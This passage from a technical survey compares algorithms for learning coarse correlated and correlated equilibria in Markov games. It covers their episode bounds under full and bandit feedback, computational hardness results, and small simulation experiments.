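Here τ runs over all histories, s is the state in which τ ends, and dₜ(τ) is the probability of τ in episode t if player i follows μ. There are exponentially many histories, but the bound doesn't depend on their number, because at each step their probabilities add up to 1.

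Memory helps a deviator only if it reveals something about the current episode that the player's own policy has not already taken into account. In the first section's example, player 2 alternated between two policies from one episode to the next. Player 1 could infer from seeing player 2 go right that Yield was the better reply, but no Markov learner could have switched back and forth that fast. Under the layered algorithm, player 2's behaviour in s₁ changes slowly. A deviator can still infer which phase of learning the episode comes from, but in most episodes of that phase the learners in x have already adapted to it.

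#### Where the rate comes from

A policy at step h moves by at most 6H·η_h per episode. The distribution over histories at step h therefore changes by a total of order T·η_{h−1}, since the step just before h moves fastest of all the earlier ones. Ignoring m, H and log A, the average regret at step h is at most of order

1/(T·η_h) + η_{h−1}/η_h + η_h·η_H².

The first term comes from learning from a uniform start, the second from changing weights, and the third from forecast error. If all step sizes were equal, the second term would be 1 and the bound would be useless.

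To bring every term down to ε, set η_H = ε^(1/3) and make each earlier step size smaller than the next by a factor of ε. The smallest is then η₁ = ε^(H − 2/3), and the learner in s₁ needs 1/(ε·η₁) episodes, so

T = ε^(−(H + 1/3)), or equivalently ε = T^(−3/(3H + 1)).

Each additional step of the game thus multiplies the number of episodes by 1/ε. The proof bounds the players' movement directly from the step sizes. It doesn't use the argument that swap regret is never negative, which is where the earlier T^(3/4) proof has a gap.

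| Steps H | Error, full feedback | Episodes for ε = 0.1 | Error, bandit feedback | Episodes for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | T^(−3/4) | 22 | T^(−3/13) | 22,000 |
| **2** | T^(−3/7) | 215 | T^(−3/16) | 215,000 |
| **4** | T^(−3/13) | 22,000 | T^(−3/22) | 2 · 10⁷ |
| **10** | T^(−3/31) | 2 · 10¹⁰ | T^(−3/40) | 2 · 10¹³ |

The analysis is not tight even for H = 1. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) proves that a related algorithm's total regret in one-shot games stays bounded as the number of rounds T grows, which gives an error of order 1/T.

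#### With the constants restored

The table leaves out constants, which matter a great deal because the bound raises them to the power H + 1/3. With a good choice of η₀, the theorem needs on the order of

(m · H³ · log A / ε)^(H + 1/3)

episodes. For the two-step example this comes to about 130 million episodes for ε = 0.1, and the bound first beats the trivial value of 2 after about 120,000. For a ten-step game with two players and two actions each, it comes to 6·10⁵⁶.

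The bound does not depend on the number of states, which is unusual. With full feedback, every learner updates after every episode, so adding states increases the computation but not the number of episodes needed.

Foster and colleagues point out that one could also treat every policy as a single action in a huge normal-form game and run a standard learner on that game. If the ten-step game has two states at every step after the first, a player who sees all actions can face about 153 million histories. The standard learner would then have to track about 2^153,000,000 deterministic policies, while the layered algorithm needs 19 small learners per player.

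Yorulmaz and colleagues tested the full-feedback algorithm for 1,000 episodes on the same four small games they used for the bandit version. In one of them, a shortcut is better in the short term but makes a bad final state more likely. The largest gain from deviating fell in all four games, even though 1,000 episodes is far too few for the theorem to guarantee anything. But none of the games has more than three steps, so the experiments don't show whether the exponential growth in H is real.

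### The bandit version

With bandit feedback, players update once per block of B episodes, estimating action values by the averages over visits described in the section on blocks. Mirror descent now runs only over distributions that give every action probability at least γ.

The reachability condition is weaker than the one in the section on minimum reachability. Play must still visit every state with probability at least β, but only under product Markov policies that give each action probability at least γ, the only kind the algorithm plays. In the version of the two-step game where both players must go left to have any chance of reaching x, the earlier condition fails because two players who always go right never reach x. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm sets γ to about 0.0016. The new condition then holds with β = 0.9·γ², which is only about 2·10⁻⁶, so the theorem applies.

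#### The high-probability bound

If all estimates are within ε_Q of the true action values, the average regret after K blocks is at most

C·K^(−3/(3H + 1)) + 2H·ε_Q + 2γA·H² + 8η₀H·ε_Q²,

where C is of order m·H³·log A for a good η₀. The first term is the full-feedback error. The second is the direct effect of wrong estimates, and the third is the cost of playing every action now and then. The last arises because noise in the estimates makes them harder to forecast.

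Setting γ = ε/(8AH²), ε_Q = ε/(8H) and K = (4C/ε)^(H + 1/3) makes each term at most ε/4. The estimates are this accurate throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ if

B = (8/(γβ)) · (H²/(2ε_Q²) + 1) · log(4KmSA/δ),

up to rounding. Multiplying K by B gives the total number of episodes, up to logarithms:

(A·H⁶/(β·ε³)) · (C/ε)^(H + 1/3).

After that many episodes, every player's average regret is at most ε, and the mixture of the policies played is an ε-CCE against history-dependent deviations. The average includes every episode of every block, so the regret bound already accounts for exploration.

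Bandit feedback multiplies the sample complexity by A·H⁶/(β·ε³) compared with full feedback. One factor of 1/ε comes from waiting for actions that players try with probability of order ε, and the other two come from estimating values to within order ε. For fixed β, the extra factor grows as 1/ε³ at every horizon, so the error exponent falls from 3/(3H + 1) to 3/(3H + 10). The drop is large for a one-step game and small for a ten-step game, where convergence is already slow with full feedback.

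This bound avoids the factor of 1/γ that multiplied estimation errors in the bound of Erez and colleagues, because neither the size of the penalty nor the bound on the players' movement depends on γ. For the original two-step example, with β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 3·10²⁰ episodes. This is far too many to run, though much fewer than the 2.5·10⁶³ from the unproved T^(8/9) bound.

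A separate assumption about β is unnecessary. If uniformly random play reaches every state with probability at least ρ, the minimum action probability guarantees β ≥ ρ·(γA)^(m(H−1)), as shown in the section on reachability. Players can ignore any state that random play never reaches, because no policy reaches it. Since γ is proportional to ε, the number of episodes then grows as ε^(−(H + 10/3 + m(H−1))). For two players and two steps, the exponent of 1/ε is 22/3 instead of 16/3.

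### Why this does not contradict the hardness theorems

Foster and colleagues proved that it is hard to find a list of T product policies whose uniform mixture is a CCE against history-dependent deviations. The layered algorithm finds such a list, and each update takes little computation. This does not contradict their theorems, because the algorithm's T is so large.

Their two-player theorem applies to a normal-form game repeated over many steps, and only to lists shorter than exp(ε²·√n/32), where √n is about the number of steps. The earlier calculation with a million episodes and ε₀ = 0.1 required a game of about 354,000 steps. On that game, the layered algorithm's bound exceeds 10^354,000 episodes. The query bound for many players is also consistent with the algorithm's bound, since the horizon in its hard games grows polynomially with m.

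With full feedback and a fixed small H, the number of episodes is polynomial in m, log A and 1/ε, so the hardness comes from long episodes. The theorems show that the complexity can't be polynomial in the size of the game, but not that it must grow as fast as (1/ε)^H.

The result also covers only CCE. For a CE, each learner would need low swap regret, and the usual construction combines the distributions from A copies into one. The combined distribution can change sharply when the copies' distributions barely change. Suppose copy 1 assigns probability 0.001 to action 2, and copy 2 assigns probability 0.001 to action 1. The player then plays each action half the time. If copy 1 raises its probability of action 2 to 0.003, the player's probability of action 1 falls to a quarter. The proof relies on policies that move no faster than their step sizes allow, so extending it to CE would require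 a new stability argument.

### Cutting a discounted game short

In a discounted game, the loss at step h is multiplied by θ^(h−1), for some discount factor θ below 1. Play may go on forever, but the discounted losses after step H′ total at most θ^(H′)/(1 − θ). The players can therefore learn as if the game ended at step H′ and choose actions uniformly at random afterwards.

This adds at most θ^(H′)/(1 − θ) to the gain from deviating. Losses are never negative, so a deviator can at best reduce its later losses to zero, and those losses were at most that large to begin with. Choosing

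H′ = log(2/((1 − θ)·ε)) / log(1/θ),

rounded up, keeps this addition below ε/2. The players then run the layered algorithm on the shortened game to accuracy ε/2.

For fixed θ, H′ grows like log(1/ε), so the number of episodes grows roughly like (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)), up to constants in the exponent. This growth is quasi-polynomial, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. With θ = 0.5 and constants dropped, ε = 0.1 takes six steps and about 2·10⁸ episodes. Halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by about 3,000, and halving it again by about 13,000, whereas the two factors would be equal for a polynomial.

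However, the number of episodes is still exponential in how far ahead the players look, because H′ is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − θ). With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the shortened game has 51 steps, and the same calculation gives more than 10⁶⁶ episodes.

The bandit version also applies if the shortened game satisfies the reachability condition. Read literally, the condition fails in a continuing game with more than one state, because it requires every state to be reachable at every step, and the first step always takes place in s₁. The condition makes sense only if it excludes states that play cannot reach at a given step.

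Yorulmaz and colleagues also simulated a two-player zero-sum game with θ = 0.9, cut off after 20 steps. The players' average value quickly approached the known value of the game. This is weak evidence of equilibrium, because a player could still gain by deviating even when the average value is right. The steps after the cutoff also carry 12% of the total weight.

### Why polynomial time is unlikely

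The matching lower bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. The problem that defines this class is to find a second dead end in a huge network of paths. As *The Hairy Ball Problem is PPAD-Complete* (2019) explains, the network is given by circuits that compute each vertex's predecessor and successor, rather than written out in full. The hypothesis is that finding a second dead end takes time exponential in the size of these circuits.

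This assumption is stronger than PPAD ≠ P. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) says it is far from clear whether the assumption is plausible, although exponential lower bounds on the number of queries support it.

In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Aviad Rubinstein proved that under this hypothesis, finding a Nash equilibrium of an n × n game to within some fixed constant takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n). The best known algorithm takes close to that, n^(O(log n)).

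Yorulmaz and colleagues transfer this hardness to discounted games in three moves:

1. They repeat the n × n game over H steps, as in the construction of Foster and colleagues, with H proportional to log n. A deviator needs only about log T steps to identify one of T policies to within a constant error, so this is long enough for any polynomial T.
2. After step H, play moves to a state where nobody loses anything.
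3. They multiply the losses at step h by θ^(H−h). Discounting then gives every step the same weight, θ^(H−1), and a deviation gains exactly θ^(H−1) times what it gains in the undiscounted game.

Because H is logarithmic in n, θ^(H−1) is only polynomially small. A sparse CCE of the discounted game with small enough polynomial error would therefore yield an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. The argument needs a hypothesis stronger than PPAD ≠ P because PPAD ≠ P gives hardness only for errors that shrink as n grows. Such errors would require a polynomially long game, and discounting would then shrink the losses exponentially.

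For every fixed θ and every constant c, the theorem gives a constant k such that no polynomial-time algorithm can find, in every two-player discounted game of size N, at most N^c product Markov policies whose uniform mixture is a CCE with error N^(−k). This holds even for a central planner who knows the game. At such accuracies the layered algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which nearly matches this lower bound. A running time between polynomial and quasi-polynomial remains possible, and Yorulmaz and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

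The lower bound also covers only mixtures of polynomially many product policies, although the paper's conclusion says it rules out polynomial-time computation of CCE in discounted games generally. V-learning, run on the shortened game, finds an ε-CCE in polynomial time for any fixed θ, because its output is not sparse and its players share a random seed when they use it.

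## What full feedback buys and what bandit feedback costs

Players who want an equilibrium at the end of learning, and don't need low regret along the way, can reach one much faster with exact feedback. V-learning's error shrinks as 1/√T. According to *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, no better rate was known for CE until January 2024, even with exact feedback. That paper improved the rate to 1/T up to logarithms. Mao, Qiu and colleagues independently reached the same rate in *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (2024). Yuepeng Yang and Cong Ma had achieved it for two-player zero-sum games in 2023 and asked whether it was also possible in general-sum games.

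### What the players are told

In these algorithms, T is the number of update rounds, and the players need not play any episodes. After each round, player i learns the expected loss and next-state probabilities for each of its actions in every state, given the other players' current policies. This information completely describes the decision process that those policies induce for player i.

Knowing its induced decision process gives a player somewhat more than full-information feedback as defined so far. The player can compute all its action values from the process by planning backwards, but it can't recover the process from the action values. When an action may lead to three or more states, a single action value doesn't determine how likely each of them is.

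### One algorithm step by step

The CE algorithm of Mao and colleagues combines parts that appeared separately in earlier sections. In round t, player i does the following:

1. In every state, each of the A copies inside its swap-regret learner proposes the distribution x that minimizes
   (η/wₜ) · ⟨x, w₁g₁ + … + wₜ₋₁gₜ₋₁ + wₜgₜ₋₁⟩ − Σₐ log x(a).
   Here gⱼ is the vector of action values in round j, multiplied by the probability with which the player chose that copy's action.
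2. The player combines the proposals into one distribution, using Blum and Mansour's construction.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it updates its value estimates:
   V(s) ← (1 − αₜ)·V(s) + αₜ·E[ ℓᵢ(s, a) + V(s′) ], with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t).

The term wₜgₜ₋₁ is the forecast that the next losses will equal the last ones. The weights wⱼ follow from the update weights αₜ. With H = 2 they are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on. In round 5, the learner adds the four past vectors with weights 1, 3, 6 and 10, then adds the latest one again with weight 15 as its forecast.

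Step 1 computes action values from the slowly changing estimates V(s′), not the true values of the current policies. The true values can jump when play in later states changes, but the estimates move by at most αₜ·H per round, which is 0.006 in round 1,000 when H = 2. The learners in each state therefore face a one-step game that hardly changes from one round to the next.

The output is V-learning's replay procedure, started at t = T. The players update every state in every round, so they sample past rounds directly, without visit counts. They also need no optimism bonuses, because V(s) is exactly the expected loss of the replay from s.

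Mao and colleagues store a value for every joint action, so the number of stored values grows exponentially with the number of players. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization* uses the form shown above, with one number per state, and proves that both forms produce the same policies.

### Why the last loss predicts the next

With exact feedback, a player's action values change only when the value estimates drift or other players change their policies. The drift is small by design. If the policies also change little, the forecast of the action values is almost right and its error adds almost no regret.

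Let M be the weighted average, over past rounds, of the players' squared policy changes in one state, and let Mᵢ be player i's part of it. The weighted swap regret Rᵢ in that state after t rounds satisfies

Rᵢ ≤ 4·A²·H·log t/(η·t) + 32·η·H³·m²/t + 8·η·m·H²·M − Mᵢ/(2048·η·H·A).

This has the same form as the path-length inequality of Erez and colleagues, plus a term for the drifting value estimates and the first round. Swap regret is never negative, so adding up over the players with η = 1/(256·m·H·√(H·A)) again limits their movement: M can be at most of order m·A³·H²·log t/t. Putting this back into the inequality gives

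Rᵢ ≤ 2048·m·H^(5/2)·A^(5/2)·log t/t.

This argument has a gap in the T^(3/4) proof because it conflicts with the minimum probability γ. Here the weights come from a known formula, so the players don't need γ and can safely use follow-the-regularized-leader.

What remains is to connect the states. The most a player can gain by deviating from the replay in one state is Rᵢ plus a weighted average of what it can gain at the next step. The weights favour recent rounds, so averaging an error of 1/j over rounds j = 1, …, t gives at most (1 + 1/H)/t. Over H steps the total is

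6144·m·H^(7/2)·A^(5/2)·log T/T.

*Near-Optimal Policy Optimization* uses a looser averaging step and obtains the bound 8192·m·H^(7/2)·A³·(log T)²/T. In the two-step example with ε = 0.1, the two bounds require about 150 million and 8 billion rounds, respectively. Mao and colleagues state their CE result only for deviations that depend on the state and the recommended action, whereas *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization* also allows deviations that depend on the history. Both proofs cover history-dependent deviations, however, because they let the deviator know which round the replay has drawn, which is more information than any history could provide.

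### Fewer rounds for a CCE when players have many actions

For a CCE, one learner per state is enough. But external regret can be negative, so the argument that bounds the players' movement no longer works.

Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by updating the values in stages, as in stage-based V-learning, and applying a known regret bound for one-shot games in each stage. Their CCE error is of order m·H³·log A·(log T)⁵/T. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, point out that the one-shot bound introduces a constant of about 10⁸.

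Their own algorithm adapts a 2025 method for one-shot games by Ashkan Soleymani, Georgios Piliouras and Gabriele Farina. Each player runs one learner per state, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). An action's score measures how much better it would have done than the player did. When every score is very negative, meaning the player has done much better than any fixed action would have, the learner lowers λ so that its action probabilities respond less to the scores.

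The proof treats λ times the action distribution as a single decision whose total weight may be less than 1. The comparison class then includes decisions with almost no weight, and the regret against those is almost 0. Regret in this enlarged problem equals ordinary external regret when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Since it can't be negative, the movement argument works again, and the CCE error is at most

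864·m·H^(7/2)·(c·log T + 2·log A + 2)/T, with c = 70·(log A)² + 2·log A + 2.

With two actions per player, this bound is about 140 million rounds in the two-step example, only slightly smaller than the CE bound of Mao and colleagues. With 100 actions, it is smaller than theirs by a factor of about 475.

### Two sets of small experiments

Mao and colleagues simulated a game with two players with two actions each, two states and two steps. If the players' actions match, the state stays the same with probability 0.8; otherwise it changes with probability 0.8. They ran their two algorithms and a CCE version with slow value updates, for which they had no proof. For all three, the equilibrium error multiplied by T levelled off, as expected under a 1/T rate. The learning rate was 0.2, about 400 times the value given in the CE theorem for a game of this size, so the fast rate seems to hold well outside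 the range the proof covers.

Yorulmaz and Basar used nine games of the same size with random payoffs, and the error shrank at roughly (log T)/T in each. But in these games the state stays the same with probability 0.8 whatever the players do. Future losses therefore add the same amount to every action's loss, and each state is in effect a separate one-shot game. The experiment doesn't test the interaction between states that makes Markov games harder.

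### What sampling noise does to the forecast

Suppose player 2 Dares half the time in Chicken. With exact feedback, player 1 learns that Daring has an expected loss of 1/2. If player 2 then changes its probability of Daring by 0.001, player 1's forecast of 1/2 is off by 0.001, and the squared error is one millionth.

Under bandit feedback, player 1 loses 0 or 1 each time it Dares. Two successive samples differ by 1 half the time, so the forecast's mean squared error is 1/2 even if no player's policy changes. Over T samples, the forecast term in the regret bound grows to order η·T. Balancing it against the initial 1/η term gives regret of order √T, the same as without forecasts.

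Averaging over blocks of B episodes doesn't help, because it divides the squared error by B but leaves only T/B updates. The regret per update is then of order √(1/B)/√(T/B), which is 1/√T for every block length, as long as there are enough blocks that the initial term in the regret bound doesn't dominate.

*Near-Optimal Policy Optimization* notes that players could approximate the exact feedback from polynomially many samples. The obvious way is to estimate the feedback to within ε from new samples in each round. That takes about 1/ε² samples per round for about 1/ε rounds. The total is about 1/ε³ samples, which is more than V-learning needs.

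No algorithm can avoid the noise in bandit feedback. Suppose a single player loses 1 in state y and 0 in state x. Going left leads to y with probability 0.5, and going right leads there with probability either 0.48 or 0.52. Randomizing evenly has an expected loss 0.01 higher than the best action in both cases, so to do better than that in both, the player has to find out which case it is in. Exact feedback reveals this in one round. With bandit feedback, after the player has gone right 2,500 times, the observed frequency of y still has a standard error of 0.01, which is half the difference between the two actions' probabilities of reaching y. Detecting a difference one tenth as large takes 100 times as many episodes.

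This player would gain little from seeing a sampled outcome of both actions in every episode, so the 1/ε² comes from noise rather than from untried actions. The general lower bound of H³SA/ε² has the same dependence on ε. Noise also appears in the analysis of V-learning, where error from random outcomes would remain even if the learner had no regret. Mao and Başar bound this error by 2·√(H³·ι/t) after t visits.

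### The methods side by side

The last column shows only the dependence on ε, without logarithms. "Full+" means that players also learn their transition probabilities. "For output" means that players need shared randomness only to play the equilibrium after learning.

| Method | Feedback | Finds | Deviations covered | Reachability | Shared randomness | Regret while learning | Episodes or rounds |
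|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization* | Full+ | CE | History-dependent | No | For output | None | 1/ε |
| Mao and colleagues (2024) | Full+ | CE, CCE | CE: state and recommendation; CCE: history-dependent | No | For output | None | 1/ε |
| Yorulmaz and Basar | Full+ | CCE | History-dependent | No | For output | None | 1/ε |
| V-learning, Jin and colleagues | Bandit | CE, CCE | History-dependent | No | For output | None | 1/ε² |
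| SPoCMAR | Bandit | Markov CCE | History-dependent | No | Throughout | None | 1/ε³ |
| AVLPR | Bandit | Markov CCE | History-dependent | No | Throughout | None | 1/ε² |
| Erez and colleagues, independent transitions | Full | CCE | Markov | No | For output | log T | 1/ε |
| Erez and colleagues, any game | Full | CE | Markov | No | For output | T^(3/4), unproved | 1/ε⁴, unproved |
| Erez and colleagues, blocks | Bandit | CE | Markov | Yes | For output | T^(8/9), unproved | 1/ε⁹, unproved |
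| Yorulmaz and colleagues | Full | CCE | History-dependent | No | For output | T^(1−3/(3H+1)) | 1/ε^(H+1/3) |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues, blocks | Bandit | CCE | History-dependent | Yes, for the policies played | For output | T^(1−3/(3H+10)) | 1/ε^(H+10/3) |

### Which gaps are necessary

For players who only want an output equilibrium, full-feedback algorithms find one in order 1/ε rounds, while the lower bound shows that bandit feedback requires at least order 1/ε². The true gap could be larger, since nobody has shown that full feedback requires 1/ε rounds, and Mao and colleagues leave lower bounds for future work. In one-shot games, *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* and *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) have removed the logarithm from the 1/T rate.

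At moderate accuracy, noise may account for the smaller part of the gap between full and bandit feedback. In the power-grid game with ten players and ε = 0.138, the CCE bound of Yorulmaz and Basar is about 20,000 rounds, against 19 million episodes for V-learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. S·A contributes a factor of 117 to this ratio of about 950, because full feedback covers every state and action at once. The extra 1/ε, which comes from noise, contributes a factor of only 7. The fast algorithms' advantage also shrinks somewhat as players are added, because their bounds grow in proportion to the number of players m, while V-learning's grows only logarithmically.

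The difference between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁹ for low swap regret has a much weaker basis. Both are upper bounds, and neither has a valid proof yet. Low regret produces an equilibrium, so the 1/ε² lower bound applies under bandit feedback, but nothing rules out a method that achieves it. Even if both published bounds are correct, the factor of 1/ε⁵ would reflect a difference between two particular methods rather than between the two kinds of feedback.

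Games with independent transitions are an exception. Their external regret is of order log T with full feedback, but with bandit feedback it must be at least of order √T in some of them, because the one-player example belongs to this class. Some gap between full and bandit feedback is therefore necessary, although the block method's T^(3/4) is probably not the best possible.

Under bandit feedback, the bound for Yorulmaz and colleagues' layered algorithm has an extra 1/ε³. In games with two or more steps, the full-feedback bound is already at least 1/ε^(7/3), above the 1/ε² lower bound, so none of the extra 1/ε³ is known to be necessary.
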